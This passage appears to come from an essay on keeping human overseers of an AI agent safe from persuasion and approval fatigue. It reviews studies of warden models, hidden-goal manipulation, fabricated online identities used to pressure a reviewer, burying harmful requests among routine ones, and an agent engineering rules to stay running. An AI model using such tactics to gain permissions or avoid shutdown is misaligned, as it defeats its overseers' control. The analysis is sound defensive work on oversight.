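The assumption about passing on persuasion is probably the least reliable. Whoever decides whether to release the model will rely on what the whisperers report. The assumption makes an exception for information that a person would feel compelled to share, but a whisperer will share what she learns anyway because reporting is her job. If the model has shown her a one-sided selection of true facts, she can pass them on without any special skill, and they may be more convincing coming from her. Her lack of power then protects the company much less.

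The developer could narrow this channel by having whisperers report only ten ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. That allows about 23 bits, far fewer than a written report. But it would stop a whisperer from describing a danger that nobody had thought to put on the form.

If a single message can persuade its reader, time limits and breaks don't help. Working in pairs doesn't help either, because the person who approves the answers reads the message first. Separation of powers still helps, as long as the persuaded whisperer can't persuade anyone else. If she can, people shouldn't read the model's free text at all. The proposal already calls for automated tests and weaker AI systems to do most of the early evaluation, and in that case they would become the main protection.

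If manipulation turned out to be easy to detect, the rules would still work, but they would provide more protection than the company needed. It could use a cheaper safeguard instead, such as an AI that reads the conversation and warns the overseer.

### An adviser that warns without blocking

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests such an adviser, which it calls a warden. After each of the main AI's messages, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a private note. It can't block or change anything, and it can't see the main AI's private reasoning.

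The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each person had half of their conversations with an honest AI and half with an AI that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to hire the weaker of two candidates or choose an investment with a high broker fee. Participants also chose between business plans and set permissions for a coding assistant. Conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns. The warden was an older and weaker model than the AI it watched. The researchers also ran 14 scenarios with AI systems in place of the people.

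| Who made the decision | Hidden goal achieved without a warden | Hidden goal achieved with a warden | Drop in honest AI's success with a warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 pp |
| AI stand-ins | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 pp |

The permissions scenario closely resembles the server company's problem. The coding assistant needed access to a website folder but tried to get access to the participant's whole home directory, and the warden reduced its success by 39 percentage points. The warden also made people less willing to grant an honest assistant access it had good reason to request. But they usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading one file, which a careful engineer might do anyway.

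These results are encouraging when applied to the agent's 90 sound and 10 harmful requests. If engineers without a warden approved 90% of the sound requests and 65.4% of the harmful ones, they would approve 81 sound requests and 6.5 harmful ones. With a warden, they would approve about 73 sound requests and 3 harmful ones, and the harmful share of approvals would fall from 7.5% to 4%. In the calculation based on Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate prevented about as many harmful approvals, but it reduced sound approvals by about 13 instead of 8. The tasks and participants were too different to conclude that a warden is better than a debate.

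The warden judges content, so it isn't a procedural safeguard. But it avoids the worst fault of a filter, because the engineers still see every message. If the agent reports that the backups have failed, a mistaken warden can call the report alarmist but can't delete it. The warden may well make that mistake, because it is instructed to look for false urgency. In the investment scenario, it treated an honest AI's emphasis on the best expected return as possible manipulation.

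The warden did worst in the hiring scenario, where its effect was only 19 points and not statistically significant. It often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering, and overseers spend much of their time on discussions like that.

The content of the warnings seems to matter. With AI stand-ins, the main AI's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its suspicions than when it only announced a risk. But an explained warning is also an argument, and participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 after a single session. An engineer who relies on the warden that much is exposed to persuasion from a second AI. The company should at least build the warden on a different model from the agent's, and have the engineers write down their own view before they read its notes.

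These results also don't rule out that manipulation is hard to detect. The main AI had instructions to pursue a hidden goal, but it had no training in getting past a warden and only one conversation to try. A warden might have much more trouble with an agent that spends six months choosing which true facts to mention.

### Testing the rules on weaker models

Rules against superhuman persuaders are hard to test before such persuaders exist. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* suggests using a weak model in place of the human. A developer would train a stronger model by rewarding it for steering conversations with the weak one towards chosen outcomes as quickly and reliably as possible. The developer could then add a word limit or a delay and measure how much the success rate falls.

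The author admits that the stronger model would probably find strings that break the weak model and look nothing like normal conversation. A rule that blocks those strings might not stop an adviser that persuades through charm. The author still considers this the least bad test available.

Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single AI stand-in predicted human decisions well, because each one made much the same choice every time. Averaging several stand-ins gave better predictions, but the stand-ins followed the warden's advice against a manipulative AI far more closely than people did. A developer that tested safeguards on stand-ins would therefore overrate any safeguard that works by giving advice.

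Such a test is still useful for finding faults. If the stronger model gets around a rule by splitting its argument across several sessions, the same tactic might work on people, and the developer should fix the rule. If it wins with gibberish, the result may not apply to people. A rule that passes the test still needs a trial with humans.

### Influence outside the session

An agent that wants wider permissions can win its overseers' trust before it asks for them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will mostly be persuaded because trusting the AI has worked out well for them, not by anything like a sales pitch. In its story of a politician and her colleague, the politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI helped her recover, and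 she learned to listen to it.

When the AI turns against her colleague, her chief of staff mentions that he has been absent, a think tank's graphs make his advice look bad, and constituents write in about an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest it can find. A page limit on the AI's own messages would have done almost nothing to protect her, because most of the case against him reached her through other people.

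To weigh the reports correctly, she needs to know where they came from. Say she starts with a 1% suspicion that the colleague is undermining her, and then sees six reports, each three times as likely to appear if he is undermining her as if he isn't. If the reports are independent, they should multiply her odds by 3^6, or 729, raising her suspicion to 88%. If all six come from the same AI, they should count as one report and raise her suspicion only to about 3%.

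The server agent has similar opportunities because it writes the incident summaries, and perhaps the handbook that a new engineer reads in her first week. If the handbook describes the recording software as a common cause of outages, she may bring that belief to a vote two years later without remembering where she got it. The company should label every document that the agent wrote, summarised or selected, and voters should also have some records that the agent has never handled. They shouldn't treat two hundred successful restarts as evidence that the agent can be trusted with the record of its own actions.

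The essay suggests letting AI systems with conflicting goals expose each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of one AI coordinate. It is not very optimistic about either measure. A person who sees one AI catch another in a lie may dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake, or start trusting the accuser too much. The server company could decide beforehand what happens when an agent is proven to have lied, such as cancelling all its open requests, so that nobody has to decide while the agent is apologising.

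An agent can also make its own view look like other people's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent that, in an unusually permissive test, invented online identities to pressure a human reviewer, who refused. The server company can limit this risk by counting only comments from people whose identities it has confirmed through channels the agent can't use.

### Arguing for an exception to the rules

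The agent may argue for relaxing the procedure instead of for a particular permission. It could say that the last twelve requests all passed, that the waiting periods added up to 36 days, and that restarts hardly need three voters. All of this may be true, and an exemption for restarts may even be sensible, but several such exemptions could leave little of the procedure in place.

The company should therefore set the rules before any request arrives, and let only people outside the exchange change them. These could be two managers who don't work with the agent or read its reports, and who meet every three months. Their changes shouldn't apply to requests the agent has already filed. If a real emergency comes up between meetings, the engineers can use the exception for claimed urgency to make one repair, but not to rewrite the rules.

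Outsiders know less than the engineers, so they depend on the engineers' account of how the rules are working. If the agent has spent months complaining about the delays, the engineers may repeat its complaints in good faith. The managers should therefore also see plain counts, such as how long each request took and how many of the harmful requests that the company itself planted got through.

The rules should make it hard to give the agent power and easy to take it away. Any one engineer should be able to refuse a request, withdraw a permission or switch the agent off, without waiting for the others. An agent could ask for a change that looks like an extra safeguard, such as a rule that two people must approve every shutdown. That rule would prevent some accidental shutdowns, but the agent could then stay running by persuading just one of the two to refuse.

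An engineer who proposes a looser rule at the quarterly meeting has done nothing wrong, and the company will learn less about its procedure if people are afraid to criticise it. But an engineer who secretly gives the agent a private chat account has bypassed the rules and should quickly lose her role as an overseer, as whisperers would.

### Tired reviewers

Overseers may abandon a procedure because it wears them out, even if nobody persuades them to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, and people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Users can also turn these prompts off.

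Of 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 105 involved problems with user review. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for users to judge the request. An agent might ask to run a script, for example, without showing what the script would do.

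Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that several subscription plans now skip most manual approvals by default, and reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they get. Most commands are safe, so that figure alone proves little. A test summarized on the website Hyrax is more worrying. In it, people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 89%. The summary is second-hand, and Anthropic was making the case for its classifier, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

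Reviewers' standards also slip over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review code from AI agents. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. The reviewers' comments suggested that habit, and not just well-founded trust, contributed to the rise, although better code may also explain it.

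Fatigue can make more review less safe than less review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews and then gets worse. Her chance of catching a dangerous action on review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With C at 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% on the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, which an automated guard either allowed or sent to the reviewer. When the guard sent her all of them, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent her only the 64% that looked riskiest. Both rates are very high, partly because the guard was poor at judging such hard cases.

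An agent could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by burying a harmful request among routine ones. If the guard sends her 88% of routine requests, she will have done 44 reviews after 50 such requests, and she has a 40% chance of missing a harmful request that comes next. If the guard sends only 26%, she is still fresh after 50 routine requests and starts to tire after about 100. These numbers assume a fatigue curve, and nobody has yet fitted one to data on people who review agents' actions.

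The seven-step procedure would exhaust the server company's staff if it applied to every request. If three voters each spend two hours on a request, 100 requests take 600 hours. If only five of those requests involve new permissions or the recording software, limiting the full procedure to those five reduces the time it takes to 30 hours and gives the voters a fair chance of staying alert.

Someone has to decide which five. Turan had three AI reviewers with different attitudes to risk label the 125 actions, and they agreed only moderately. The most pragmatic one labeled 87 safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. The company should sort requests by what they would change rather than by how risky they seem, because software can check what a request would change. It should also add up the permissions that the agent collects through routine requests, since these can be dangerous in combination.

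People may review a few large proposals more carefully than many small ones. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though this may be because plans give people more to disagree with. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and having someone re-examine long runs of approvals by the same reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether the agent's messages become longer, more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer shows signs of fatigue. An agent that has learned to do this may be exploiting that fatigue, whether or not anyone intended it.

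### The price of being careful

Some of the procedure's drawbacks are easy to fix. During the three days without contact, the agent may discover that its request was a mistake, and the voters would want to know. The company can give the agent a button that withdraws the request. Pressing it sends the voters a single bit and can't win the agent any permission.

The loss of speed is harder to avoid. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode, which removes most manual approvals, complete about 25% more proposed code changes than others. The customers who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, and more changes aren't necessarily better ones. But a manager who sees that figure will reasonably ask whether the company benefits enough from its three voters and three-day wait to justify the delay.

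Rivals that ask fewer questions will increase the pressure. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* predicts that people who distrust very capable AI systems will be slowed down by their distrust and lose out to people who trust the systems. The server company might find a rival's good results more convincing than anything its own agent could write.

Those results may be misleading for a long time. Suppose one harmful approval in 100 leads to a disaster. A rival that makes nine harmful approvals a year has a 91% chance of avoiding disaster in one year, and a 64% chance of avoiding it for five years. A careful company that makes three a year has an 86% chance over the same five years. So most of the careless rivals would still be in business after five years, with faster growth and a clean record. Their managers would probably credit their own good judgement.

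The server company can reduce its disadvantage by using the full procedure only for the few requests that could do lasting damage and approving routine restarts in minutes. It will still be slower on the risky requests than a rival that approves them immediately, so it would need customers, insurers or regulators to value the full procedure before a disaster happens.
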